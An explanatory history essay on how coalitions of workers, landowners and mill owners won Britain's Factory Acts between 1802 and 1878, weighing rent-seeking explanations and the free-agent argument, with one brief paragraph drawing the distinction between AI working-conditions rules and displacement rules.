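# How coalitions won factory regulation in industrial Britain, and what this suggests for AI at work

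## The factory system and the laws that regulated it

The Factory Acts are the British laws, from 1802 on, that regulated hours, ages, schooling and safety in factories. Parliament began with pauper apprentices in cotton and woollen mills, then covered other children, then women, and by 1878 had one code for factories and workshops in most trades. Sidney Webb, the socialist writer who wrote the preface to *A History of Factory Legislation* by Hutchins and Harrison (1911), remarked that each statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". This piecemeal approach explains much of what looks odd in the Acts, such as an 1833 law that covered silk mills but not lace.

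### How powered mills changed work

Spinners and weavers who worked by hand kept irregular hours. Hutchins and Harrison describe hand weavers who might do nothing on Monday and then work fifteen or sixteen hours on Friday and Saturday, while children worked the same hours beside them. In a powered mill, a water wheel or steam engine drove the machines through shafts, so everybody started and stopped together. According to a pamphlet of 1825, the usual working day in Manchester ran from six in the morning to eight at night, with half an hour for breakfast in most mills and fifty minutes or an hour for dinner. On three or four days a week, the children spent those breaks cleaning the machinery.

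Work stopped when the river ran low or the engine broke, and owners wanted to make up the lost time. The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1833* limited working hours but allowed for this. A water mill could make up lost time at a rate of three hours a week, and a mill with a broken engine could do so at an hour a day for twelve working days.

Competition also gradually lengthened the working day. The Leeds surgeon Charles Turner Thackrah, whom Hutchins and Harrison quote, described the process in 1831. One large manufacturer with orders to fill asked his workers to return from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and five minutes became ten. The extra output let a mill sell more cheaply, so its rivals had to follow, and after that no single master could shorten the day without a loss. Thackrah thought the masters he had talked to were humane, but he concluded that only legislation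 could reverse the trend.

Mills relied heavily on children. According to UK Parliament, some 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills in 1800, and over the next decade children under 13 made up as much as a fifth of the industry's workers. Many of the apprentices were orphans. Early mills often stood beside streams in valleys where labour was scarce, and parishes responsible for destitute children were glad to send them there, sometimes paying £5 to have a child taken. Once steam power let owners build mills in towns, they could hire local children and save the cost of housing and feeding them. Contemporaries called these local children "free", meaning only that no indenture bound them to a master.

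The adults needed the children too. A cotton spinner worked with several piecers, children who joined the threads that broke on his machine, and he often hired them himself. Hutchins and Harrison report that in seventy Lancashire mills surveyed by a government commission in the 1830s, operatives rather than owners employed about half the workers under eighteen. This gave spinners an interest in cheap labour, and one witness said they would rather take a child for a shilling or so than pay an older one three to seven. A spinner's output also fell once his piecers went home, so both sides in the later debates knew that a law sending children home after ten hours might stop the men as well.

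Hutchins and Harrison found no figures good enough to settle whether children fared worse in mills than in cottage industry. They point to framework knitting, a hand trade in which women and children reportedly worked from five or six in the morning until ten at night. But the mills gathered many children under one roof, where doctors and magistrates could see them.

### The elder Peel and the Act of 1802

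Officials first took notice of factory conditions in 1784, when an infectious fever broke out at the cotton works at Radcliffe, near Manchester, owned by Sir Robert Peel, father of the prime minister of the same name. The county magistrates called in a group of Manchester doctors, including Thomas Percival. The doctors could not tell how the fever had started, but they blamed crowding and overwork for its spread and asked for a shorter working day, above all for children under fourteen. The magistrates then resolved to stop binding parish apprentices to any mill that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 Percival's circle, by then the Manchester Board of Health, proposed asking Parliament for general laws.

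A criminal case added to the unease. In 1801 a court sentenced a man named Jouvaux to twelve months' hard labour for ill-treating and overworking his sixteen child apprentices, who did embroidery and shared two beds.

Peel, now a member of Parliament, brought in his Bill the next year. He said his own factories were grossly mismanaged and he wanted a law to put them right because he had no time to do it himself. In 1816 he told a parliamentary committee that he had at one time employed nearly a thousand such children, and that the overseers, whose pay depended on output, had often made them work too long. He was promoting a new Bill by then, but his account fits what the doctors had found at Radcliffe.

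The *Factory Act 1802*, also known as the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act, applied to mills with at least three apprentices or twenty other workers. All these mills had to whitewash their walls twice a year and let in fresh air. Most of the other rules covered only apprentices. They limited work to twelve hours a day, phased out night work, and required lessons in reading, writing and arithmetic, a new suit of clothes each year, and no more than two apprentices to a bed. One MP proposed covering everyone in every factory, but opponents said it would be absurd to apply a measure about apprentices' education to free labour.

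Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the House treated the Bill as an extension of the Poor Law of 1601, which had directed parishes to apprentice destitute children. Public authorities had put such children into the mills and could hardly refuse to look after them, which largely explains why the Bill met little or no opposition.

The Act had little practical effect because it relied on local magistrates to enforce it. In *Origins of the Factory Acts*, the historian Joanna Innes still considers it important for the principle it established. Later campaigners could argue that Parliament had already accepted that factory conditions were its business, and only had to decide how far regulation should go.

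### From cotton apprentices to workshops

Robert Owen, who ran large cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, tried to widen the law in 1815. His draft Bill, which Peel took up, would have covered textile mills with twenty or more workers, barred children under ten, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day and provided for paid inspectors. Parliament weakened the Bill over four years of hearings and delay. The Act of 1819 covered only cotton mills, set the minimum age at nine, limited anyone under sixteen to twelve hours a day and left enforcement to magistrates. It was the first Act to limit the hours of children who were not parish apprentices. Amending Acts in 1825 and 1831 shortened Saturdays and raised the age of protection to eighteen, but still only in cotton mills.

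The Act of 1833 extended regulation to wool, flax and silk and created the first salaried inspectors. The UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1844* gave those inspectors a central office in London. Hutchins and Harrison record that it also applied the limits for young persons to women. From then on the protected persons, whose hours the Acts limited directly, were children under 13, young persons from 13 to 17, and women.

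In *Ten Hours Act*, the historian John Harrison describes the law of 1847 as the result of a sustained campaign in Parliament and the mill districts. It limited women and young persons in textile mills to ten hours of work on five days and eight on Saturday. Some owners evaded the limit by employing these workers in relays, so that the mill ran longer than any of them could legally work. In 1850 Parliament responded by requiring their work to fall between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., but the change also added half an hour of work a day, as The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878* shows.

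The *Factory Acts Extension Act 1867* extended regulation to ironworks, foundries, glassworks, paper mills and printers, along with any premises where fifty or more people worked in manufacturing. Six days later, the *Workshop Regulation Act 1867* covered smaller workplaces. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* combined all the factory and workshop law into one statute.

Hours in the table are hours of work without meal breaks, except where an entry mentions meals.

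| Act | Workplaces and workers | Limits on hours | Enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in mills with 3 or more apprentices or 20 or more other workers | 12 a day; no work from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. after a transition | Magistrates, who appointed two visitors each year | UK Parliament |
| 1819 | Cotton mills; all under 16, with under-9s barred | 12 a day | Magistrates | Hutchins and Harrison |
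| 1833 | Powered textile mills except lace; all under 18, with under-9s barred except in silk | Under 13: 9 a day (10 in silk) and 48 a week, phased in by age; 13 to 17: 12 a day and 69 a week; no night work under 18 | Four government inspectors | UK Parliament |
| 1844 | Textile factories; children from 8, young persons, women | Children 6½ a day; young persons and women 12 | Inspectors and sub-inspectors with a right of entry; surgeons to certify ages | UK Parliament; The Peel Web; Hutchins and Harrison |
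| 1847 | Textile mills; young persons and women | 10 a day on five days, 8 on Saturday | The same inspectorate | Harrison |
| 1850 | Textile factories; young persons and women | 10½ a day, between 6 and 6 or 7 and 7 | The same inspectorate | The Peel Web |
| 1867, factories | Named trades, and premises with 50 or more workers; children, young persons, women | Existing factory limits, with modifications | The same inspectorate | UK Parliament |
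| 1867, workshops | Smaller workplaces; children from 8, young persons, women | Children 6½ a day; young persons and women 12, with at least 1½ for meals and rest | Local officers with a magistrate's order; factory inspectors could also enter | UK Parliament |
| 1878 | Factories and workshops in most trades; children from 10, young persons, women | In textile factories, young persons and women: a 12-hour span with 2 hours for meals, shorter on Saturday; children: half-days or alternate days | Government inspectors | UK Parliament |

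No law in the table limited the hours of adult men, except the 1802 Act, which covered adult apprentices because it set no upper age limit.

### Who could vote, and how Parliament inquired

Before 1832, men could vote in county elections if they held freehold land worth forty shillings a year. In boroughs, which were towns with their own seats in Parliament, local custom decided who could vote. Some boroughs let a large share of men vote, while in others a few dozen property holders or members of the town corporation chose the MP. Manchester and Leeds, at the centre of the textile districts, had no MPs of their own.

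The Reform Act of 1832 gave both towns seats. It extended the borough vote to men who occupied premises worth £10 a year, and the county vote to various leaseholders and tenants. Roughly one adult man in five in England and Wales could then vote. Few mill workers lived in houses worth £10 a year, and the Act expressly confined its new votes to men. Until 1872 voters declared their choice in public, where a landlord or employer could hear it. MPs drew no salary, and until 1858 most had to own substantial property. Bills also had to pass the House of Lords, where landed families held most of the seats by inheritance.

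Working men in the boroughs gained the vote in large numbers only with the second Reform Act, which became law on 15 August 1867, the same day as the Factory Acts Extension Act. By then the main limits on textile hours had been in force for more than a decade.

Parliament learned about factories mainly through two kinds of inquiry. A select committee consists of members of Parliament who hear witnesses and report on a question. Examples include Peel's committee of 1816 and the one that the Tory MP Michael Sadler chaired in 1832. A royal commission consists of government appointees, who may travel to gather evidence. Mill owners who disliked the results of Sadler's committee pressed for a commission to examine the mills on the spot, and it began work in 1833.

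### The puzzle, and what a coalition is

Landowners and employers dominated both Houses of Parliament, yet over half a century they imposed limits on employers for the benefit of people who mostly could not vote them out. Sympathy for children cannot fully explain this, because children in many hand trades had as strong a claim to it and most of them waited until the 1860s for legal protection. The mill workers also could not have carried a Bill through Parliament by themselves.

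Much of the answer is coalition, which here means groups with different motives working for the same law. The Act of 1802 had a majority but no such coalition behind it. Hutchins and Harrison find no great movement of popular sympathy behind the reformers of the 1790s, and no organised body pressed the magistrates to enforce the Act. A coalition can lose a Bill and come back with another, as the supporters of a ten-hour day did repeatedly between 1830 and 1847.

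A single-interest lobby may be as persistent as a coalition, but its members all want the same benefit. Owen faced such a lobby when he called the textile manufacturers of Glasgow together before he went to Parliament. He proposed a petition to abolish the duties on cotton and a request for shorter hours and better conditions in the mills. They cheered the petition and rejected the request. The Short Time Committees, local bodies made up largely of mill workers that organised the ten-hours campaign, drew on a much odder mixture of people. In 1844 the *Leeds Mercury* called them a "strange combination of Socialists, Chartists and ultra Tories". The Chartists were radicals who wanted the vote for all men.

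### Working conditions and displacement

The Factory Acts regulated working conditions. They limited how long people could work, at what age and near what machinery. They did not address displacement, which is the loss of work or earnings when a machine or an AI system takes over a task. A rule on displacement could forbid or tax the machine, set a minimum wage in the old craft, or fund support and retraining for people who lost their living. None of the Acts in the table did any of this. The same distinction applies to AI at work, where a limit on software that monitors or dismisses staff is a rule on working conditions, while a levy on firms that replace staff with AI is a rule on displacement.

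Lord Howick told the Commons in 1844 that he agreed with Adam Smith that restrictions on industry are unjust when they are meant to enrich a particular class, but he defended restrictions that guard workers and the community against moral or physical harm. This distinction is one reason Parliament might accept a cap on children's hours but refuse a tax on power looms to keep up the income of hand-loom weavers. The cap clearly protected children from harm, while many MPs would have seen the tax as a transfer from one class to another, however badly the weavers needed it.

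The two kinds of rule can still have overlapping effects, and some campaigners hoped they would. Early in the ten-hours campaign, a public meeting at Leeds resolved that limiting children's hours would bring unemployed men back into work.

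## Who gained and who lost from factory regulation

A group's material interest in a law is how the law affects the group's income, costs or property. Its stated motive is the reason its members give in public. The two coincided in the Leeds resolution, but they often differ. A person who stands to gain from a law may still be sincere about the children it protects.

Since the 1970s, several economists have looked for material interests behind the Factory Acts, usually under the heading of rent-seeking, which means using law to gain income by restricting competitors. Rent-seeking costs everyone else through higher prices. The economist Gordon Tullock also counted the resources people spend lobbying for such laws, as Makovi (2015) explains in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*.

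Economists and historians have suggested four main groups that gained: owners of steam-powered mills, skilled spinners, workers who did not depend on their children's wages, and landowners. Some of these claims conflict. If the spinners brought about the Act of 1833 at the owners' expense, it can hardly have been the owners' scheme.

### Steam mills and water mills

The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large textile manufacturers wanted the 1833 Act because it hurt their rivals more than it hurt them. Water mills, which had to make up lost days, relied more on children than steam mills in the towns did. Limiting children's hours would therefore raise costs most in the water mills, which would produce less. Prices would rise, and the steam mills would sell at the higher price with little extra cost.

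The Reform Act of 1832 had just brought large manufacturers into Parliament, and Marvel argued that the 1833 Act passed "because of the new political power granted to the textile industry". The history blog Jane Takes on History quotes this phrase in its post *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor*.

Country mills had relied heavily on children. The economic historian Carolyn Tuttle conservatively estimates that apprentices made up a third of their workers around 1784, and 80 to 90 per cent in some mills. There is no reliable national count for the 1830s that separates water mills from steam mills. In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, Nardinelli (1980) used inspectors' reports on particular districts and factories to estimate that the proportion of children was 50 to 200 per cent higher in water mills than in steam mills. At the low end of this range, children were 21 per cent of the workers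 in water mills and 14 per cent in steam mills. He thought 14 per cent was probably too high, since the figure for Manchester was 11 per cent.

An invented example shows how an owner can gain from a law that raises his own costs. Suppose a country mill and a town mill each spend 100 pence to make a bundle of yarn, including a normal return on capital, and sell it for 100 pence. Child labour accounts for 20 pence of the cost at the country mill and 10 pence at the town mill. A new law raises the cost of child labour by 50 per cent, so a bundle now costs the country mill 110 pence and the town mill 105. Whether each owner gains or loses depends on how much the price of yarn rises.

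| Price of yarn after the law | Country mill, cost 110 pence | Town mill, cost 105 pence |
|---|---|---|
| 104 pence | Loses 6 pence a bundle | Loses 1 penny a bundle |
| 107 pence | Loses 3 pence | Gains 2 pence |
| 112 pence | Gains 2 pence | Gains 7 pence |

The town mill gains if the price rises by 7 per cent, but if it rises by only 4 per cent both mills lose, though the town owner loses less than his rival. Marvel's explanation therefore requires a large enough rise in price as well as a difference in costs.

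Robert Hyde Greg, whose family owned the water-powered Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, denied that owners could get such a rise. He told the royal commission of 1833 that competition kept owners from passing on their costs, and that sales fell by a greater proportion than prices rose (Toms and Shepherd, 2017, *Accounting and social conflict*). Greg had a stake in the outcome, but if he was even roughly right about demand, a steam-mill owner could expect to gain little from the Act.

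The example also exaggerates the gap between the mills, because children earned less than other workers and so made up a smaller share of costs than of the workforce. Suppose that a child earned a quarter of what other workers earned, and that wages were half the cost of turning raw cotton into yarn, roughly as in Greg's own figures. On Nardinelli's estimates, a 50 per cent rise in the cost of child labour would then have added about 1.6 per cent to costs in a water mill and 1 per cent in a steam mill, giving the steam mills only a small advantage. Lost time could have hurt the country mills more than the higher cost of child labour. Once the younger children had worked their nine hours, an owner had to find a second set or manage without, and a second set was hard to find in a remote valley.

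Marvel looked for support in how officials enforced the Act. If large owners had wanted the Act to hurt small mills, one would expect penalties to fall most heavily on those mills, and *Jane Takes on History* reports that Marvel found they did. He was not certain whether this was because large mills had influence or because small mills committed more offences. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, supports the second explanation. It says that small mills and water mills had the worst conditions in every respect and were already dying out.

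The wording of the Act also fits Marvel's theory poorly. It let water mills make up lost time, a surprising concession if their rivals shaped the Act. It also exempted silk mills from most of the rules on child labour, although they had the largest proportion of children in the textile industry. Nardinelli infers that legislators hesitated to restrict child labour in industries that could not do without it. This would explain lighter treatment for the mills that most needed children, whereas Marvel's theory requires heavier treatment for at least some of them.

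### The spinners and their assistants

In 1837 Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist who opposed limits on adult hours, accused the cotton spinners of using the children to shorten their own working day. *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* (Özgür, 2012) reprints the charge. Spinners were only about a twentieth of the operatives, but they were powerful. They had failed to win a ten-hour day through their union and knew that Parliament would not legislate for adults, so they spread what Senior called an unfounded picture of cruelty to children. They hoped for a ten-hour limit on everybody under 18, which would in practice limit the men's day too.

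Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison turned this accusation into economic theory in *A Rent-Seeking Explanation of the British Factory Acts* (1984). They argued that skilled men used the law to restrict labour that competed with theirs. In a later article with Robert Ekelund, which Özgür discusses, they called the operatives, particularly the spinners, key to explaining the 1833 Act.

A shortage of child workers could raise or lower a man's wages, depending on whether children could do his job or only assist him. If children could do men's work, a shortage of them would raise the demand for men. William Cooke Taylor, who defended the factories in an 1844 book, thought the unions were counting on this. He also thought they expected a ten-hour day to require about a fifth more mills, which would all need workers. But piecers assisted spinners rather than replacing them, so higher wages for piecers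 made a spinner's work less profitable. A spinner might gain from a shorter day, or from higher prices if owners shared the proceeds, but he was unlikely to gain from a shortage of piecers.

Senior's own account of the years after 1833 supports this. Parents lost the wages of children under thirteen, and spinners had to pay more for older assistants. Taylor reported that the number of Manchester factory children aged nine to thirteen fell from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839. He expected owners to fill the gap with untrained migrants from Wales, Scotland and Ireland, who would soon compete with the men. The Act may not have caused the whole fall, since Nardinelli found that rising incomes and new machinery were already reducing child labour. Still, the historian Peter Kirby, whom Özgür quotes, judges that the Act would "almost certainly have been contrary to the wishes of spinners",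 because it cut their families' incomes.

The Act also fell short of what the operatives had campaigned for, which was a ten-hour limit for everyone under 18. It allowed twelve hours for the older ones and let owners use two sets of younger children while the men worked on. Toms and Shepherd record that the ten-hours campaigners boycotted the royal commission and regarded the Act as a setback. Anyone who explains the Act as rent-seeking has to explain why such a capable lobby got a law it had not campaigned for.

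Özgür objects more generally that workers without votes could not have formed an effective pressure group, and that Senior's story of deception itself shows how little power they had. The first claim goes too far, because men without votes could still strike, petition and find witnesses. But if they could succeed only by arousing pity for children, the explanation should also include the MPs who felt that pity or found it useful.

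### Families that lived on children's wages

A worker may compete with other people's children for work while also depending on his own children's earnings. In *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2005) built a mathematical model based on this conflict to help explain when workers will support a ban on child labour.

The model has skilled and unskilled workers, and children can do only unskilled work. A ban on child labour makes unskilled labour scarcer, which raises the pay of unskilled adults. It harms people whose skills or capital are used alongside child labour, because the labour they need becomes more expensive.

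An unskilled parent has to weigh the higher wage against the children's lost earnings. Suppose a labourer earns 20 shillings a week and a ban on child labour would raise his pay by 10 per cent, or 2 shillings. His household gains 1 shilling a week if his children earn 1 shilling between them, but loses 4 if they earn 6. The household gains money only if *gW* is greater than *C*, where *W* is the adult's wage, *g* is the proportion by which a ban raises it, and *C* is the children's earnings.

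The children's earnings depend on how many children there are and whether they go to school, and parents make these choices years before any vote on a ban. A couple with six children and no money for school fees cannot easily reverse those choices, so they will oppose the law, while a couple with two children at school will tend to support it. A country can remain for a long time with mostly large families, children at work and few workers who want a ban, or with mostly small families, children in school and many people who support one.

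In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, technological change can build support for a ban on child labour. When new methods raise the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, schooling becomes a better investment. Younger parents have fewer children and educate them, so more unskilled adults gain from a ban. Once the ban is in force, large families earn less, which encourages parents to have fewer children and sustains support for the law.

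If this is right, child labour laws should follow a period of growing wage inequality and arrive as families become smaller. Doepke and Zilibotti find both in Britain. But the birth rate in England and Wales began its long fall only in the 1870s, so the model fits the code of 1878 much better than the laws of 1833 or 1847. By itself, the model also doesn't explain how workers got what they wanted when most of them had no vote.

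It is more useful for explaining why operatives disagreed among themselves. An unemployed man with grown-up children and a spinner with three of his children working at his machine could have opposite interests in the same clause.

### Landowners against manufacturers

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), which Özgür sets against Senior's letter, the historian and social philosopher Karl Polanyi gave working people almost no part in winning the factory laws. He argued that landowners backed the laws to resist the manufacturers. Landowners lived on rents and the clergy on tithes, and both incomes depended on the price of grain. Manufacturers wanted cheap food, which meant ending the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain. Their growing power threatened rents and tithes, so the Church and the landed families roused the people against the mill owners.

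Some facts fit this account well. Several leading opponents of factory regulation had ties to the Anti-Corn Law League, the manufacturers' campaign against the grain duties. Taylor complained in 1844 that landowners and mine owners used their power in Parliament to keep their own industries exempt from the law. Nardinelli notes that the Mines Act of 1842 restricted child labour far less than the Factory Acts did.

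The dates fit Polanyi's account less well. He placed the landowners' turn to factory laws in 1834, when Parliament abolished the Speenhamland system, under which parishes had topped up low wages. But the first Act with paid inspectors passed in 1833, and the elder Peel's Act dated from 1802. Landed MPs also voted both for and against a ten-hour limit.

A shorter day in a Manchester mill did not raise the price of wheat, so a landowner could profit only indirectly, if the law weakened the manufacturers or won him popular support against them. It is clearer that the law cost him nothing, because he owned no mill. He could therefore act on sympathy, religious duty or dislike of manufacturers without losing money.

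### What divided the mill owners

Toms and Shepherd compared mill owners' public statements with their surviving ledgers and found both steam and water owners among the leading opponents of the ten-hour day. Marvel's account predicts that the two groups would have taken different sides. Greg's mill at Quarry Bank ran on water, while Holland Hoole based his figures on a steam mill in Manchester. Religion and party do not separate supporters from opponents either, since the opponents included Anglican Tories such as Hugh Hornby Birley and John Pooley as well as Whigs from outside the Church of England, such as Greg, Hoole, and Henry and Edmund Ashworth. The Ashworths took no parish apprentices and no children under nine, yet they fought regulation as hard as anybody.

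Marvel's account could still be right, because this evidence concerns only a few prominent men, and an owner who opposed a ten-hour day might have accepted or even preferred the Act of 1833. Greg later led the opposition to factory inspection with the Ashworths, and his opposition fits Marvel's account because he had a water mill and parish apprentices.

Toms and Shepherd trace the division to machinery, the supply of labour and the resulting costs. Cotton mills used two main kinds of spinning machine, the throstle, which spun continuously, and the mule, which alternated between drawing out the thread and winding it on. Quarry Bank used throstles. Workers had to be organised and paid differently for each machine, so mills in the same trade could have quite different costs.

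Greg and the Ashworths were also short of workers. The Ashworths shut out union members after strikes and riots in 1830, and in 1834 and 1835 their mills stood idle for lack of workers. They joined Greg in recruiting poor farm labourers from the south of England. To attract and keep workers, both firms spent heavily on cottages and education. These costs were the same however long the mill ran, so shorter hours left the owners with less yarn to sell to cover them.

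John Fielden of Todmorden and William Kenworthy of Blackburn, who campaigned for the ten-hour day, had the opposite problem, because their districts were full of handloom weavers who had lost their work to power looms. In 1826 rioters attacked machinery in the weaving towns, and after Fielden opened a new mill in 1829 he had to turn away scores of weavers every week. Kenworthy, who had improved the power loom, wrote that long hours had turned inventions into drudgery and put inventors' lives in danger. Both men wanted new machines without the disorder that unemployment brought. Fielden argued that a ten-hour law would create jobs for the weavers without much loss of profit, though owners disputed the effect on profits for years.

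Fielden's mills had a long tradition of working ten-hour days, so a law would change little for him and a great deal for competitors who ran longer. Toms and Shepherd therefore describe him as wanting a "level playing field". He had tried to stay out of the trap that the surgeon Thackrah had described in Leeds, and he is a clearer example than any of the steam owners of an employer who stood to gain from restricting his rivals. But he was also a radical who had listened to Robert Owen's lectures on co-operation, and nobody can now say how much of his support came from conviction and how much from commercial interest.

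### Whether the gainers caused the law

The American economist Bruce Yandle named alliances of this kind in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). As Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains, Baptists supported limits on alcohol sales for religious reasons, and bootleggers supported them because illegal sales were profitable. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, while the bootleggers have money at stake in it. Yandle saw labour as well as business in the second role. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour both want protection from competition and technological change.

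Jane Takes on History describes a case from later American politics that suggests how to test for a bootlegger. In 1977 Congress required electric utilities to install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from smoke. Utilities that burned low-sulphur coal were already keeping pollution down without them, so concern for clean air cannot explain why they had to install scrubbers too. The explanation is that the United Mine Workers wanted to protect its members in the East from competition with non-union mines in the West, which produced the cleaner coal.

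The same test suggests, unexpectedly, that the special interests that shaped the 1833 Act were those of firms seeking relief from it. Concern for children cannot explain why silk mills got easier terms, or why a water mill could run extra hours after a drought. Both provisions favoured owners who depended heavily on children, and no clause served the steam mills as plainly.

Yandle later called his own theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. One weakness is that people can profit from a law they did nothing to bring about. To show that a gain helped cause a law, one needs evidence that those who gained expected to, that they acted on that expectation, and that without them the law would have failed or taken another form. Marvel's steam owners may have gained from the 1833 Act, but the evidence that they worked for it is thin. The spinners certainly acted, but they got a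 law they did not want. Many of the landowners who voted for shorter hours had no obvious income to gain.

Fielden comes closest to meeting all three conditions. He knew how a ten-hour law would affect his trade, he campaigned for it in print and in Parliament, and he used Kenworthy's cost figures to answer the other owners. Toms and Shepherd doubt that the campaign would have succeeded as quickly without such evidence. Their main evidence is a comparison between 1833, when almost no one but the opponents had accounts to use, and the 1840s, when supporters had them too. Much else changed in between, so the comparison suggests that the friendly owners helped but can't show how much.

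Material interest could also help a law by weakening resistance to it. If new machinery was already reducing the need for child workers, as Nardinelli argues, a limit on their hours cost the average mill owner a little less each year. He could decide that the law was no longer worth much trouble to oppose, even if he did not want it and gained nothing from it.

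## Why the law protected children and women but not men

By 1833 few members of Parliament denied that they could limit children's hours, but limiting adults' hours was more controversial. In the language of the time, adults were "free agents" who could supposedly bargain over work without the law's protection. Children could not, so by this reasoning the state could limit only their hours.

### The free-agent argument

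The royal commission of 1833 accepted half of this. According to Hutchins and Harrison, its first report found that children commonly worked as long as adults, that many suffered in health and schooling, and that they were not "free agents", so Parliament had a case for stepping in.

On 3 May 1844, John Arthur Roebuck, the Radical MP for Bath, asked the Commons to rule out any interference with adults' contracts over hours. According to *Commons Chamber* in Hansard, the official record of debates, he argued that a labourer had the strongest interest in making a wise contract and knew his own circumstances best, so no general rule could fit every case as well as his own judgement. Anyone who wanted to interfere, Roebuck said, had to show better knowledge or a greater interest than the labourer's. They also had to show that the proposed law would cure the evil, as well as proving that an evil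 existed. He excluded children from this argument because they could not judge for themselves and were in other people's power.

The premise about children holds up well, but more because of who bargained for them than because of their age. A parent or a spinner usually agreed the child's terms of work, and either might gain from a longer day. The factory inspector Leonard Horner knew of parents who took their children out of a mill that had introduced half-days for schooling and sent them to work elsewhere for higher wages.

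The premise about adults is much weaker. James Kay, a Manchester doctor who himself opposed state limits on hours, wrote in 1832 that "whilst the engine runs the people must work". A man could choose between mills, but he could not arrange to leave at five if the machines ran until seven. Roebuck fairly objected that factory hands earned more than farm labourers and, because they worked together in large numbers, could combine against a master.

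Adult workers did try to win shorter hours by striking. Fielden, the Todmorden mill owner, proposed that all adults strike for an eight-hour day at twelve hours' pay when the 1833 Act came into operation. The organisers postponed the strike twice, then dropped it. Workers in Oldham did walk out in April 1834, but they were back within a week. The demand was ambitious, so its failure doesn't prove that the men could never have bargained for ten hours. But a few years later, operatives told a Manchester meeting that they could only follow the machine or starve.

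Roebuck's claim that workers knew their own interests could also support a law. In the late 1840s, when some owners wanted to undo the new ten-hour limit, Horner questioned 10,270 men. Seventy per cent of them preferred ten hours even if their wages fell.

### What the economists wrote

Blaug (1958), in *The Classical Economists and the Factory Acts*, divides the economists' debate into a first phase from 1819 to 1844 and a second over the Ten Hours Bill. The first phase ended when the law first covered adult women.

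Some leading economists supported regulating children's work. In 1833 J. R. McCulloch, a follower of David Ricardo, wrote to Lord Ashley, the Tory MP who had taken over the ten-hours cause in Parliament, to say he hoped Ashley's Bill would succeed. McCulloch would not interfere between adults and their masters, but he thought it absurd to claim that children could judge such matters. Nassau Senior, however, opposed a ten-hour limit even for the young, arguing that their work in cotton mills was so light that they could do it for very long hours.

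John Stuart Mill found a gap in the argument against protecting adults. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he imagined that workers could get the same pay for nine hours as for ten if everybody stopped at nine. Each worker would still gain by working the tenth hour while the others went home, and once enough people did so, the tenth hour would become compulsory again. Every worker could be a good judge of his own interest and still need a law to secure it. Mill offered this as an illustration and did not recommend such a law. The surgeon Thackrah had seen the same problem among the masters of Leeds.

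Politicians were less consistent than the economists. In March 1844 Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, attacked a ten-hour limit with arguments that applied equally to a twelve-hour one, but in May he defended a twelve-hour limit for women. Roebuck told the House that accounts of misery in the factories were exaggerated. Six years earlier he had written to his wife that it froze his blood to see a Glasgow cotton mill full of young women, some of them heavily pregnant, who stood for twelve hours in the heat. Hutchins and Harrison conclude that both sides used phrases about free labour when it suited them and never divided clearly on the principle.

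### Why men campaigned for children's hours

In 1818 the Manchester cotton spinners petitioned for a day of ten and a half hours, including meals, for everyone. Parliament would not consider it, so the campaigners changed their request but still aimed to shorten everyone's hours. A Manchester newspaper that supported them explained in March 1832 that Michael Sadler's Bill covered only the young to get round the economists' objection to restraining free labour, though the effect of a limit that really worked "must have been to interfere with the labour of adults also".

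The men expected to go home when their young helpers did. Charles Hindley, the MP for Ashton, called mill work "family labour" and said Parliament was mistaken to think it could legislate for children alone. But limiting children's hours shortened the men's day less reliably than the campaigners hoped. One witness told Sadler's committee that a spinner with three piecers would send them out one at a time, so that two did the work of three and he could carry on another hour or more. Lancashire operatives therefore wanted the law to stop the engines after a fixed number of hours.

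E. C. Tufnell, who collected evidence for the 1833 commission, noticed that people defended the Bill on different grounds in different places. In Parliament they spoke of cruelty to children. In the mill districts, he reported, not one witness who favoured the Bill gave that reason, and he concluded that humanity had not "the smallest weight" with them. That conclusion goes too far, because the Short Time Committees were boycotting the commission and he had not heard from many of the people he was judging. A man could also want both a shorter day for himself and rest for his child. But Tufnell was right that the Bill was meant to shorten adults' hours as well as protect children.

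### How the 1833 Act separated the two aims

*The Industrial Revolution* describes how the government's commissioners tried to deal with child labour separately and leave other workers' hours to agreement. They already had a model in some mills that ran day and night, which employed two sets of people for twelve hours each, or three sets for eight, according to the extract on The Peel Web from their report.

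The Act limited children under thirteen to 48 hours a week, an average of eight hours a day over six days. It also let anyone under eighteen work at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. An owner could therefore employ one group of children from 5.30 until one o'clock and a second group from one until 8.30. Each child would work seven and a half hours, and the men could have a helper for all fifteen hours.

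| Worker | Sadler's Ten Hours Bill | Act of 1833, fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 10 | 10 hours | 8 on average, 9 at most |
| Young person of 15 | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Man of 30 | No limit, but his young helpers leave after 10 hours | No limit, and a second set of children can replace the first |

Ministers pointed out that they were giving young children more protection than the ten-hours campaigners had asked for. The campaigners replied that the purpose of using two sets of children in turn was to keep adults at work for sixteen hours.

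The Act prevented the children's limit from giving men a ten-hour day. But it also held young persons to twelve hours, and because most mills needed them as well as children, men usually had a twelve-hour day too. Horner thought in 1840 that the twelve-hour limit was probably effective in nine-tenths of mills.

Mills often did not employ two sets of children. Horner found that most mills which still employed children under thirteen managed without them for the remaining four hours. Other mills looked for children old enough to work full time. Witnesses told a select committee in 1838 that the weekly wage of these older children had risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. The spinners paid this wage out of their own earnings, so the men lost money through a law that did not shorten their day.

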